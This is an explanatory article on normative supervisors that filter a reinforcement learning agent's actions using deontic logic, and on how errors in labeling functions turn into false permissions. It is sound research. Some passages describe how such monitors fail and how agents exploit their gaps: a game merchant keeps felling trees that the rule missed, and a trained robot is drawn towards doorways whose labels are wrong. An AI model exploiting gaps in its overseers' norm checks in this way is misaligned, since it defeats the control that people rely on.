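# Turning what a learning agent perceives into the facts that norms refer to

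## What does a normative supervisor need to know about the world?

A normative supervisor is a program that checks a learning agent's possible actions against a set of norms, such as laws, ethical principles or the house rules of a building. It combines machine learning with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Researchers build these supervisors because an agent that learns from rewards picks up whatever behaviour earns reward, and it is hard to tell from the trained agent which rules it will follow. The supervisor can apply a norm only if it has the facts the norm refers to.

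Suppose a delivery robot arrives at a doorway with a parcel, and a norm forbids it to enter a private place unless someone has invited it. The norm is easy to apply once the supervisor knows whether the place is private and whether the robot has been invited. But the robot's hardware supplies only camera images, an estimate of position and perhaps a log of messages. Software has to derive the two facts from this data before any reasoning about norms can start.

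### From states to labels

The robot is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial which action in each situation brings the most reward over time. The usual mathematical model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states (the ways the world can be), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state. In Q-learning, the method used in the experiments below, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues from there, with later rewards usually counting for less. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

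Nothing in this description contains the word "private". To state norms over it one has to add a labeling function, which Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis at TU Wien, writes as

L: S → 2^AP

AP is a fixed list of named facts ("atomic propositions"), and 2^AP is the set of all selections one can make from that list. L therefore takes a state and returns the facts on the list that hold there. For the doorway, let AP contain just "private" and "invited", and consider three states:

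- s1: the robot stands before the reading room of a public library. L(s1) = { }
- s2: the robot stands before a flat, and nobody has asked it in. L(s2) = {private}
- s3: the same flat, but the tenant has asked for the parcel to go in the kitchen. L(s3) = {private, invited}

Nothing else about the states, such as the colour of the door or the weight of the parcel, can affect a verdict. Two states with the same labels are therefore interchangeable under the norms, even if they differ in ways that no proposition in AP describes.

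In Neufeld's thesis, the supervisor takes every label in L(s) as a fact, and for every label on the list that L(s) leaves out, it adds the negation as a fact. In s1, it therefore starts from "not private" and "not invited", which it treats as just as certain as "private" in s2. It has no way to mark a label as unknown. This does no harm as long as the labels are complete, but if a label is missing because no sensor checked for it, the supervisor still treats it as false.

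### Obligation, prohibition, permission

Norms that require, forbid or permit something are regulative norms. Deontic logic writes them with three operators: O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted". Obligation is the basic one, and it defines the other two (¬ stands for "not"):

F(p) = O(¬p)

P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

A prohibition on entering is an obligation not to enter, and the robot has permission to enter when it has no such obligation. Logicians call this weak permission. A norm may also grant permission expressly.

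Most norms are conditional. For example, F(enter | private) means that entering is forbidden when the place is private. To derive F(enter) for a particular place, the supervisor also needs the fact "private". This step is called factual detachment. Even if the norm is well drafted and the logic is sound, whether the supervisor derives the prohibition depends on that one label. The thesis defines a violation as a pair O(φ) and ¬φ, meaning that something obligatory is not the case. Permissions cannot be violated, so a robot that is permitted to enter but stays in the corridor commits no violation.

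### How the supervisor fits into the agent

The design comes from Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They put the supervisor inside the control loop of an agent that has already finished its training, between two existing parts. Before it comes the localization module, which identifies the current state and lists the actions available there. After it comes the policy. At each time step the supervisor does the following:

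1. One translator turns the state into facts, and another turns the norms into logical rules. Some of these are constitutive rules, which link a concrete move to the more abstract act that a norm forbids.
2. SPINdle, a theorem prover, computes which obligations and prohibitions follow. It works in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it.
3. The supervisor removes every action whose prohibition follows and passes the remaining ones to the policy, which takes the one with the highest Q.

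Suppose that training has given the delivery robot its highest Q for entering, a lower one for waiting at the door and the lowest for driving away. The three states then come out like this:

| State | Facts supplied | Prohibition derived | Actions left | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, library | not private, not invited | none | enter, wait, drive away | enter |
| s2, flat | private, not invited | entering | wait, drive away | wait |
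| s3, flat, invited | private, invited | none, because the invitation is an exception | enter, wait, drive away | enter |

When the norms rule out every action, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each action, it assumes that the agent ought to take it, counts how many rules then apply and how many are overridden, and subtracts the second count from the first. It passes the highest-scoring action to the policy, which chooses if several tie. The supervisor also saves a report with the state in which the violation occurred.

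The agent and the norms stay separate, so an engineer can change a norm without retraining the agent. The drawback is that the supervisor has no plan of its own. It works from the current state and some basic knowledge of how the environment behaves, and according to the thesis, it can only stop actions that are immediately problematic.

### Filtering and penalties

The supervisor can remove actions while the agent acts, and it can also assign penalties while the agent trains. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, calls the second use norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent keeps its ordinary reward and gets a second one, which is a fixed negative number whenever the facts and norms imply that its action is prohibited, and zero otherwise. It learns to optimize both. The size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as best at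 avoiding violations, since doubling the penalty doubles every policy's violation score and does not change their ranking.

Neufeld argues for penalties with an example close to the doorway case. An autonomous vehicle follows a road that runs into private property it may not enter. With filtering alone, it learns of the prohibition only on arrival and has to turn back, whereas with penalties in training it can choose another route from the start.

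She tested this on a tiny version of the arcade game Pac-Man, a board of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. Pac-Man earns points for eating the ghost after swallowing a "power pellet" that makes it "scared", and the norms forbid eating it. The results over 1,000 test games:

| Set-up | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Filtering only | 46.6% | 0.0 |
| Penalties only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
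| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Filtering enforced the norm but badly hurt the agent's play, while penalties helped its play but left about a sixth of the violations in place. We can't tell from one small board how this carries over to larger tasks. Still, it makes sense that filtering would enforce the norm and penalties would help the agent play well, because an agent trained without the norm keeps pursuing things the norm forbids.

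Filtering and assigning penalties both rely on the same labels. Neufeld notes that the supervisor needs no model of the environment, only something like "a simple labelling function" that maps states to the propositions true in them. A wrong label spoils the current decision when the supervisor filters, and when it assigns penalties, the error also affects what the agent learns, an effect that would remain after someone repaired the sensor.

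### Why the game tests hid the problem

That function was about as simple as it could be in the full-sized game. Neufeld and colleagues' 2021 tests used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with two ghosts and ran in batches of 100 games. An agent trained to hunt scared ghosts ate an average of 0.89 blue and 0.81 orange ghosts per game without the supervisor, and none with it. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports larger tests of 1,000 games, in which the supervisor reduced the averages from 0.87 for each ghost to 0.023 and 0.02. Almost all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was stuck between two scared ghosts and every available move was forbidden.

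None of the violations in this tally could have come from a misperceived ghost. The supervisor received Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether each ghost was scared, and the available moves. The game program stores all of these as variables, so labeling only meant copying them. The tests are good evidence that the reasoning works with correct facts, but they didn't cover errors in those facts.

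The game did contain a more manageable kind of uncertainty, since nobody could tell where a ghost would move next. The norms therefore counted any move that could reasonably end in eating a ghost as a violation, which in practice meant staying at least one cell away from a scared ghost's current position. This caution restricts the agent little when that position is known to the exact cell.

One odd case, in which Pac-Man and a ghost entered the power pellet's cell at the same moment, came closer to the real difficulty. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no prohibition applied. The game then switched the ghost to "scared" before working out who had eaten whom, and Pac-Man ate it. The supervisor's label was correct when Pac-Man chose its move but out of date when Pac-Man ate the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues (2021) compared this to an agent that acts unethically because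 it cannot recognise the act as unethical. They added a norm that kept Pac-Man out of such spots when a ghost was near, and the violations in that test disappeared. This is weak evidence that the norm worked, since there had been only about one such violation in 100 games, and none occurred in the later run of 1,000 games even without the extra norm. The repair also relied on exact coordinates, like everything else in the game.

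Neufeld and colleagues write in their 2022 paper that in more complex applications, the supervisor's ability to reason accurately will depend on how accurately the agent can approximate the relevant features of its environment. They do not discuss the issue further.

### Three ways for a label to fail

A robot in the street has to compute labels such as "private" from its observation o, because no program stores them in a variable that it could copy. The observation is the part of the true state s that the robot's sensors deliver, possibly distorted. The computed labels L'(o) are correct when L'(o) = L(s), and they can be wrong for three different reasons.

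Sensors make errors. Glare hides half of a door sign, or the position estimate is off by two metres and places the robot at the shop next door, which is open to the public. The observation is still related to the fact in question, but it is incomplete or inaccurate. Better cameras help, and so does a second look from another angle.

Facts can also be hidden. If the tenant invites the robot by phoning the depot, and the depot never passes the message on, s2 and s3 produce the same observation at the door, with the same sign, closed door and empty message log. L' is a function, so it returns the same labels for both states and must be wrong in at least one of them. Neither a better camera nor more training on camera images can fix this. The robot needs another channel, such as a query to the depot or a ring at the bell. Without one, the missing label becomes the fact "not invited", and the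 robot stays outside when it could have gone in. The robot can also make the opposite mistake if the tenant withdraws an invitation by phone and the robot's log still shows the old one.

The last reason is that categories are vague. It is unclear, for example, whether "private" covers the shared stairwell of a block of flats, a porch, or a shop that has closed for the evening with its door ajar. Even if the robot had perfect sensors and a complete record of every message, people with all the same information could still disagree about these cases, because the meaning of the word does not settle them. L(s) then has no agreed value to check L'(o) against, and more data will not supply one. Either someone has to decide how the word applies to such places, or the supervisor needs a way to act without that decision.

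## How do sensor readings become facts such as harm or trespass?

An agent's sensors supply data such as camera images and coordinates, not facts such as trespass, theft or harm. Designers can write part of the translation from data to facts as explicit rules, which anyone can read and correct. The labeling function has to do the rest, and how much that is varies between designs.

### Rules that say what counts as what

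A constitutive rule has the form "x counts as y in context c", written C(x, y | c) in deontic logic. Usually x is more concrete than y, as when walking counts as moving. The idea goes back to the American philosopher John Searle, who distinguished brute facts from institutional facts. In chess, the arrangement of carved pieces of wood on the board is a brute fact, which would hold even if nobody had ever played the game. Checkmate is an institutional fact because it exists only through the rules of chess, which make certain arrangements count as checkmate.

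Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives the example of a shop, where taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing if the person is not the store's manager. That condition is the context c. "Without paying" is arguably already an institutional matter, since handing over a banknote is a payment only because other rules make it one, so constitutive rules can build on one another. These rules don't forbid anything, so the fact that the act counts as stealing has consequences only if a regulative norm forbids stealing.

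### How moving north becomes eating a ghost

Neufeld and colleagues built a chain of this kind for Pac-Man. The supervisor had one norm to enforce, F(eat(pacman, ghost)), but the game's only actions are North, South, East, West and Stop. The rules therefore have to connect eating with the moves and coordinates that the game supplies.

The lowest-level rules use coordinates to define a range for each of Pac-Man's five actions. If Pac-Man is at (i, j), North leads to (i, j+1), and a ghost counts as "in north range" if it is at most one horizontal or vertical step from that cell. Under the next rule, moving North counts as eating the ghost if the ghost is scared and in north range.

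The prohibition then has to travel down the same chain. If going North counts as eating a ghost, an agent that must not eat ghosts must not go North:

scared, in north range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬North)

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3), with a scared ghost two cells above at (2, 5) and no walls nearby. The rules give these verdicts:

| Move | Leads to | Steps from there to the ghost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
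| North | (2, 4) | 1 | forbidden |
| Stop | (2, 3) | 2 | allowed |
| East | (3, 3) | 3 | allowed |
| West | (1, 3) | 3 | allowed |
| South | (2, 2) | 3 | allowed |

Going North would make Pac-Man eat the ghost only if the ghost moved down at the same moment. The ghost could just as well move up or sideways, and then going North would be harmless. The supervisor forbids North anyway, following what Neufeld and colleagues call a "cautious" model of action.

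This rule stretches the ordinary meaning of "counts as", since stepping towards a ghost may lead to eating it but isn't eating it. The rule combines a definition of eating with a prediction about where the ghost can be one step later. The prediction is safe because the designers know that ghosts move one cell at a time.

Some of the conversion from sensor readings to facts also happens outside the logic, because the theorem prover never calculates distances. At each step, a translator program looks at the current coordinates and writes the matching rules, for example that Pac-Man at (2, 3) and a ghost at (2, 4) make "in north range" true. Neufeld and colleagues found this faster than giving the prover every possible rule in advance. But someone who reads only the norm "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" cannot see what distance counts as too near, because that number is in the translator.

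### Rules for the doorway

Besides defeasible rules (⇒), defeasible deontic logic has strict rules (→), which have no exceptions, and defeaters (⇝), which cannot establish anything themselves and only block the conclusion of a defeasible rule. Neufeld and colleagues use defeaters to express permissions. With these tools the doorway needs four rules:

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| private, enter → trespass | Entering a private place counts as trespass. |
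| ⇒ O(¬trespass) | Do not trespass. |
| private, O(¬trespass) ⇒ O(¬enter) | If trespass is forbidden, do not enter a private place. |
| invited ⇝ P(enter) | An invitation permits entry. |

To derive an obligation, the prover looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then collects all the rules for the opposite conclusion, each of which must either not apply or be defeated by a stronger rule. When the robot is at the flat without an invitation, the third rule applies and nothing opposes it, so the robot must not enter. Once the label "invited" is present, the permission applies too. No stronger rule defeats it, so the prover can no longer derive the prohibition. This is a strong permission, because a norm expressly grants it. At the library, the label "private" is missing, so no prohibition arises and the robot has only a weak permission.

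If the building's manager wants to keep everyone out during a fire alarm, she can add a rule that forbids entry while the alarm sounds and rank it above the invitation. The other rules stay as they are.

These rules handle invited guests inconsistently. An invitation permits the robot to enter, but the first rule still counts entering as trespass, which is forbidden. The filter lets the robot in because it checks only the action "enter", but a program that searched the robot's record for trespass would report a violation on every invited visit. The problem goes away if the exception is part of the definition, so that entering a private place doesn't count as trespass when the robot has an invitation. Alcaraz's exemption for the store manager works this way, and it matches how people talk, since they don't call an invited guest a trespasser.

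An exception can also be written as a permission, without changing the definition of the fact. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni designed a game in which a merchant crosses a forest and collects wood and ore to sell at a market. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, and deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly, which the norms forbid. A strong permission, attached to the act of picking up wood, allows it if the merchant carries none yet.

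A real robot needs one more layer at the bottom to determine which movements count as entering, because its motors have no command called "enter". Rolling forward for half a second counts if the robot would cross the threshold in that time. On the cautious reading, it also counts if the wheels might slip and carry the robot over the threshold. In a narrow corridor lined with flats whose doors are open, the cautious reading could stop the robot from driving past them.

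The chain ends at three items: the distance to the threshold, "invited" and "private". Sensors can measure the distance, and a message log can show whether someone was invited if people use it. Further rules could define "private", for example that a place counts as private if the building plan lists it as a flat. As long as somebody keeps the plan up to date, that rule is useful because trespass can at least be judged using existing records.

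### Where the chain breaks for harm

Suppose a robot must not harm anyone. Some cases resemble the ghost rules. Rolling forward counts as driving into a person if someone stands within stopping distance, and driving into a person counts as harm. To apply these rules, the robot needs a distance, which it can measure, and the label "person", which a detector can try to supply.

Refining a rule can replace one term that no sensor detects with another. Suppose the robot leaves the parcel on the doormat, and the tenant comes out and falls over it. One could write a rule that leaving a parcel on the floor counts as harm in contexts where someone is likely to trip over it, but no sensor detects "likely to trip". If the condition is changed to "the tenant has difficulty walking", no sensor at the door detects that either, and the rule now misses a healthy visitor who steps out in the dark.

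Trespass depends on what already holds when the robot enters, namely the status of the place and whether the robot was invited, but harm from leaving a parcel depends on what happens afterwards. Leaving the parcel may cause an injury but does not count as one, and a "counts as" rule cannot express the probability of an injury. The Pac-Man rules avoided this problem because a ghost has only a few possible next positions, which can be listed. Nobody has such a list of the ways a parcel might injure a tenant.

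A designer can then choose a substitute that sensors can measure, such as "never leave a parcel within a metre of a door". This rule forbids many harmless deliveries and allows a parcel on the stairs. Such substitutes can fail even in the merchant game, which has only seven actions. Under the first definition, only picking up wood counted as deforestation. The merchant obeyed and took one piece of wood, but it kept felling trees and leaving the wood behind, because felling had earned it a small reward during training. Neufeld and colleagues could see this gap because they could watch the whole forest, and in a second version they added a rule that felling also counts as deforestation.

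Alternatively, the designer can make "harm" itself a label and let a program, the labeling function, decide when it applies. The method used in the merchant game turns norms into constraints on behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues give a guarantee for this method, provided that the norms mention only labels or terms that constitutive rules define from labels. A "harm" label meets this condition trivially, but the whole difficulty of deciding what counts as harm is then in the labeling function, where no rule can help.

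### Where other designs draw the line

Much work on safe reinforcement learning uses linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, so the labels must already be assigned, and it has no constitutive rules. The method for the merchant game therefore applies the constitutive rules beforehand. It uses the theorem prover to check every possible set of labels for norm violations, then writes a formula that keeps the agent out of states with the violating sets.

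Each added label doubles the work, but the program has to run only once, before training. The published formula names the labels present in a bad state but omits the absent ones. If the bad state is a robot inside a private place without an invitation, the formula becomes "never both inside and private". Taken literally, this also bans invited visits, so a designer would have to add "and not invited".

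Labels on states also don't show which action an agent takes. A car stopped at a red light is in the same state whether the driver is about to wait or drive off. Neufeld and colleagues describe an action by the labels before and after it, so felling a tree becomes "at a tree, then at wood". As they point out, the merchant produces the same change by walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies, so a ban on felling written this way would also forbid that walk. Similarly, "outside, then inside" describes a robot entering through a doorway, but also one that a child has pushed over the threshold.

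A reward machine is a finite automaton that the designer builds directly, in place of a temporal formula. At each step it reads the labels and gives a reward that depends on its current state. Someone still has to write the separate program that turns environment states into labels.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) separates the agent from the norms more strictly. The agent and the "restraining bolt" that imposes the norms each have their own sensors and their own description of the world. In the paper's example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the bolt requires one drink and one snack per guest and no alcohol for minors. The robot can locate people and drinks, but it cannot detect guests' ages and has no record of who has been served what. The bolt tracks this information, gives the robot extra reward for following the rules,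 and sends it only the current state of an automaton that records how far the requirements have been met.

They also tested the idea on the arcade game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent perceived the paddle and the ball, while the bolt detected the bricks and required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. Two agents learned to do this under the same bolt, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also shoot.

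This means the agent doesn't have to perceive the facts, but the bolt still needs them. Something has to detect who at the party is a minor, and De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the bolt has sensors for this. They prove that the agent can learn the best policy without seeing the bolt's facts. One step of the proof drops these facts from the prediction of what happens next, which is valid only if the agent's observations and the automaton's state already contain all the information in the facts that matters for the prediction.

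Whether a robot at a doorway can learn that a place is private before it goes in depends on how the designer words the norm. For "never be inside a private place without an invitation", the automaton needs two states, one for no violation so far and one for a violation. The robot would learn from it that the place was private only after going in. The designer could instead write "if the place ahead is private and there is no invitation, do not be inside at the next step". This automaton needs a separate warning state, which it enters while the robot is still at the door, so the robot can learn to stay out.

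*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, the later version by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, drops the separate sensors. Its labeling function works on the agent's own states, and the automaton also reads the agent's action, so a norm can mention "enter" directly. This version covers only regulative norms, not constitutive rules, so either "trespass" has to be a ready-made label or the designer has to spell out its definition in every norm that uses it.

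Alcaraz's thesis uses arguments between models of several interested parties, which he calls avatars, for and against applying a norm. In his main example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road where stopping is forbidden. A function turns the raw state, which contains the speed, the time, GPS data and an image of the surroundings, into facts such as "stopped", "on road", "taxi" and "nearest parking within 40 metres". The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The law enforcement avatar replies that there is parking nearby, which defeats the exemption, so the taxi has violated the norm.

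Alcaraz advises against long chains of constitutive rules because they make the system harder to design. He recommends that the labeling function produce as many facts as possible, regardless of their later use, so that one rule is enough to get from a fact to an argument. This shifts work from the rules to the labeling function. His avatars also judge only the state that the taxi has reached, whereas the cautious Pac-Man rules depend on what a move might lead to. The avatars therefore don't have to reason about probabilities, but the agent has to commit violations in training to learn from them.

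Unlike the Pac-Man supervisor, his logic allows a proposition to be undefined as well as true or false, but this gives only limited protection against missing facts. The taxi loses its exemption if it is "not in service", which by his definition holds exactly when "in service" is undefined. A failure to read the duty roster would therefore remove the exemption. That error is cautious, but if "not" appeared in the condition for an exemption, a missing fact would grant it.

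### The black box at the bottom

All these designs rely on a program to turn the state into the first facts, but leave it largely unspecified. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) criticise research on temporal logic, restraining bolts and reward machines for treating this program, the labeling function, "as a black box", though they name one exception. They argue that this makes a specification harder to carry over to a new task, invites errors, and undermines the main attraction of logical formulas, which is that people can read them. For example, anyone can understand the doorway norm "do not enter if private", but readers of the norm never see the code that defines "private" for the robot.

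Their remedy is to put the definition into the formula. In ordinary temporal logic, "the robot has reached the box" is a single symbol, and a programmer has to write the test behind it. Olivieri and colleagues let the formula contain the test. A warehouse robot at position (x, y) has reached the right box at (x₀, y₀) if

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² and ID = H123 and weight < 10

A general-purpose solver checks this against the current values. The designer writes no labeling code, and a reader can see that "reached" means within distance r. In Pac-Man, the same approach would put the one-step limit into the norm base, where someone could question it.

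They tried this on several tasks in two simulated environments. In one, the agent drove a car around an empty parking lot. The experiments compared training methods and did not measure how often labels were wrong. In simulation, the solver also received the car's coordinates as numbers, so these tests share a limitation with Pac-Man.

For the doorway, the method would cover much of what the supervisor needs. It checks "inside" by comparing coordinates with the floor plan, and "invited" by searching the message log for an entry for this flat with today's date. An inspector who reads the formula for "invited" can see that it misses invitations made by phone. "Private" could be looked up in the building plan, but if the robot has to recognise a private place from a camera image, the designer can't write a short formula over pixels to do it.

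Alcaraz lists three ways to compute the first facts. A designer can write tests on variables, such as whether the speed exceeds the limit, or functions that generate facts, such as the number of cars nearby. He suggests using another AI system, such as a classifier or a language model, for images, sound and text, but warns that this takes more resources and is harder to set up. He says that extracting brute facts from observations when nobody supplies them "would be a major advance", and leaves it for future work.

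## How does a wrong label become a wrong permission?

The program that supplies the first facts will sometimes supply wrong ones. The effect on the robot's behavior depends on where the rules use the wrong fact. A missed fact can let the robot into a flat it isn't allowed to enter, or keep it out of a kitchen the tenant has invited it into.

### How a missing fact switches off a rule

A prohibition follows only from a rule whose conditions hold. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), the prover discards a rule if even one fact in its condition is absent.

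Take the private flat with no invitation, and suppose that glare on the door sign makes the labeling function miss "private". The supervisor then goes through these steps:

1. It starts from the facts "not private" and "not invited".
2. The rule against entering private places needs the fact "private", which is absent, so the prover discards the rule.
3. No other rule supports an obligation to stay out. After an exhaustive search, the prover marks that obligation as refuted.
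4. "Enter" stays on the list of actions, and the robot goes in because entering has the highest Q.

At the public library, the supervisor goes through the same steps and reaches the same result. Leaving "private" out in step 1 instead of negating it would not help, because the prover discards a rule whenever a fact the rule requires is absent, whether or not the opposite is present.

A spurious fact can have the same effect. Suppose the labeling function correctly outputs "private" but also outputs "invited", because it has matched a message meant for another courier to this door. The permission then blocks the prohibition, just as it would with a real invitation.

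With two labels there are only four possible inputs:

| Labels reported | Entering |
|---|---|
| none | allowed |
| invited | allowed |
| private | forbidden |
| private, invited | allowed |

Of the four combinations of "private" and "invited", only "private" without "invited" forbids entry. When the place really is private and the robot has no invitation, a single labeling error produces a false permission, whether the labeling function drops "private" or adds "invited".

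Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, computes a table like this with a program. For each action and each set of labels that the norms mention, the program calls the theorem prover once and stores the number of violations. Building the table for the merchant game took 484 milliseconds and cut training time by about 99.5%, because the agent could look up verdicts instead of calling the prover at every step. Neufeld built the table for speed, but a designer could also search it for label sets where one wrong label turns "forbidden" into "allowed".

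### Each exception reverses the direction

The building manager's rule for fire alarms forbids entry while the alarm sounds, and it outranks an invitation. Suppose the manager adds one more rule, which ranks higher still and lets the robot in during an alarm if the fire brigade has called it, say to carry equipment. Four facts now bear on entering:

| Fact | Its role | If the label is missing | If the label is spurious |
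|---|---|---|---|
| private | triggers the prohibition | false permission | false prohibition |
| invited | exception | false prohibition | false permission |
| alarm | overrides the invitation | false permission | false prohibition |
| called by the fire brigade | overrides the alarm | false prohibition | false permission |

A labelling error favours entry if it misses a fact that counts against entering or adds a false one that counts in favour. Each exception switches which kind of error favours entry.

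A wrong label matters only if the verdict depends on it. If the robot fails to hear the alarm outside a flat that it is forbidden to enter with or without an alarm, the verdict stays the same. Two errors can also cancel out. If the labeling function misses both "private" and "invited" at the flat with an invitation, the resulting permission happens to be correct. Checking the outcome won't reveal the fault, and the same detector may wrongly let the robot into the flat next door.

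The same label can also forbid an action under one norm and permit an action under another. Suppose the building's rules also forbid leaving a parcel unattended unless the place is private. If the detector misses that a place is private, the robot may walk in but may not leave the parcel there. If an engineer makes the detector report "private" more readily, the robot will trespass less often but will leave more parcels unattended in public places. No single setting of the detector is cautious for both norms, so the designer has to decide which way to err for each norm separately.

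### Why weak permission turns a missed trigger into a licence

As Neufeld makes explicit in the 2024 paper, the original supervisor gives weak permission to every action whose prohibition the prover cannot derive, so a permission needs no proof of its own. The agent therefore gets the same permission in the library, in a private flat with a hidden sign, and in a kind of place for which nobody has written a rule.

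Weak permission can also come from a conflict between norms. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If both rules apply and nobody has ranked them, the logic derives neither the ban nor the requirement, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. A false "emergency" label would therefore lift the ban, even though no norm grants permission and the emergency rule does not override the ban. Similarly, suppose the robot at the doorway must go in when someone inside calls for help, and nobody has ranked this rule against the trespass rule. Mistaking a loud television drama for a call for help might then lift the ban on entering.

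A strong permission needs a norm that expressly allows the act. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a sign at a traffic light that permits U-turns, where the general rule forbids them. A spurious label can create such a permission, though a missed one cannot. In the small Pac-Man game, Neufeld added a norm that expressly permitted eating the ghost. The agent trained with penalties then ate exactly as many ghosts, and won exactly as many games, as the agent trained without any norms. That permission was intentional and always applied, but a faulty detector that reported "invited" at every door would have the same effect on the delivery robot, since no entry would ever bring a penalty.

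Designers could instead forbid every entry that no norm explicitly allows. Failing to label a place "private" would then do no harm, but the robot also could not enter the library until somebody wrote a norm permitting it.

A missing label helps the agent if the label would have triggered a norm, but counts against the agent if it would have shown that the agent complied. In the 2024 paper, Neufeld defines a violation as a case where the prover can derive an obligation but not its fulfilment. Suppose the robot has to ring before it opens a door. If it rings but the microphone does not pick up the bell, the supervisor counts a violation.

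### Duties that arise only after a violation

Some norms, which deontic logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once someone has broken another norm. In the merchant game, Neufeld forbids the merchant to enter dangerous areas, but if it is in one and bandits attack, it must negotiate, which it does by giving up its goods.

A similar norm for the doorway could require a robot that has entered a private place without an invitation to leave at once and notify the tenant. This duty does not reliably correct false permissions, because it depends on the same labels as the prohibition. If the labeling function misses "private", the prover derives neither the prohibition nor the duty. The robot goes in, stays until the delivery is done and notifies nobody. The duty helps only if something corrects the label once the robot is inside, such as a camera that detects a bed.

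Unnoticed violations are also missing from the records. Neufeld proposes a module that writes a report whenever the agent takes an action with at least one counted violation. If the detector misses the label "private", the module counts no violations and writes no report. The more private places the detector misses, the fewer reports there are, so an inspector cannot use a clean record as evidence that the labels are good.

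Governatori and colleagues write such duties as chains. In one of their examples, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or failing that pay 5% interest, or failing that 10%. The duty to pay 5% interest arises only if the prover has derived the duty to pay on time and the facts do not include an on-time payment. If the system never registers the invoice, it therefore derives no duty to pay anything, not even interest. If it loses the record of a punctual payment, it derives a duty to pay interest on a bill already paid.

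A duty of this kind is easily confused with an exception. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard puzzle about a cottage that must not have a fence. If it does have one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea is an exception and may have a fence. White paint makes the violation less bad but does not remove it. Encoding the rule about paint as "there may be a fence if it is white" would wrongly permit white fences. Likewise, "the robot may enter if it notifies the tenant afterwards" would permit trespass as long as the robot gave notice.

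Hatschka and colleagues point out that the seaside rule, a true exception, cancels both the ban and the duty to paint the fence white. Likewise, if the labeling function wrongly outputs the exception "invited", the robot may enter and has no duty to leave or notify anyone.

### A thousand doorways

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how often such errors could occur. Suppose the robot comes to 1,000 doorways, of which 200 are private, and it has an invitation at 20 of the private ones. The labeling function detects "private" in 95% of private places and falsely reports it in 5% of the others. It detects 80% of invitations and falsely reports an invitation in 2% of cases without one. The errors are independent.

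At the 180 private doorways without an invitation, the supervisor forbids entry only if the labeling function outputs "private" and does not output "invited". This happens with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. In the remaining 6.9% of cases the robot may enter, which gives 180 × 0.069 ≈ 12.4 false permissions. Of these, 9 come from a missed "private" and 3.4 from a false "invited".

False prohibitions arise in two ways. At the 800 doorways that are not private, the robot has to stay out if the labeling function outputs "private" but not "invited". This happens in 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of cases, or at about 39 doorways. At the 20 doorways with an invitation, the robot has to stay out if the function detects "private" but misses the invitation. This happens in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, or at about 4 more doorways.

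| True situation | Doorways | Entry allowed | Entry forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 800 | 760.8 | 39.2 (wrong) |
| Private, no invitation | 180 | 12.4 (wrong) | 167.6 |
| Private, invitation | 20 | 16.2 | 3.8 (wrong) |

The supervisor issues about 12 false permissions and 43 false prohibitions. It allows entry at about 789 doorways in all, so only 1.6% of its permissions are wrong.

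If the robot's task sends it only to private doors, the detectors are no worse than before, and an uninvited robot still gets in 6.9% of the time. But the 761 correct permissions at public places are gone, leaving 16.2 correct permissions and the same 12.4 false ones, so 43% of the remaining permissions are wrong. Someone who had tested the robot on a mixed sample of doorways and found 98.4% of its permissions correct would have badly overestimated how well it would do on this task.

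False permissions also increase with the number of exceptions. If the norms had ten exceptions instead of one, each with its own label and a 2% false alarm rate, the 180 uninvited visits would produce about 40 false permissions instead of 12, assuming none of the exceptions really applied. A better "private" detector would help only to a point. With a single exception, a detector that caught 99% of private places would reduce false permissions to about 5.4, and two thirds of those would come from spurious invitations.

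### How training leads to the mislabeled doors

This can happen even if nobody sends the robot to private doors. Suppose that private courtyards make good shortcuts and the robot may choose its own route. Its task reward then leads the robot to try private courtyards, and the supervisor rules out most of them. The remaining courtyards are those where the robot has an invitation and those with wrong labels, in a ratio of roughly 16 to 12.

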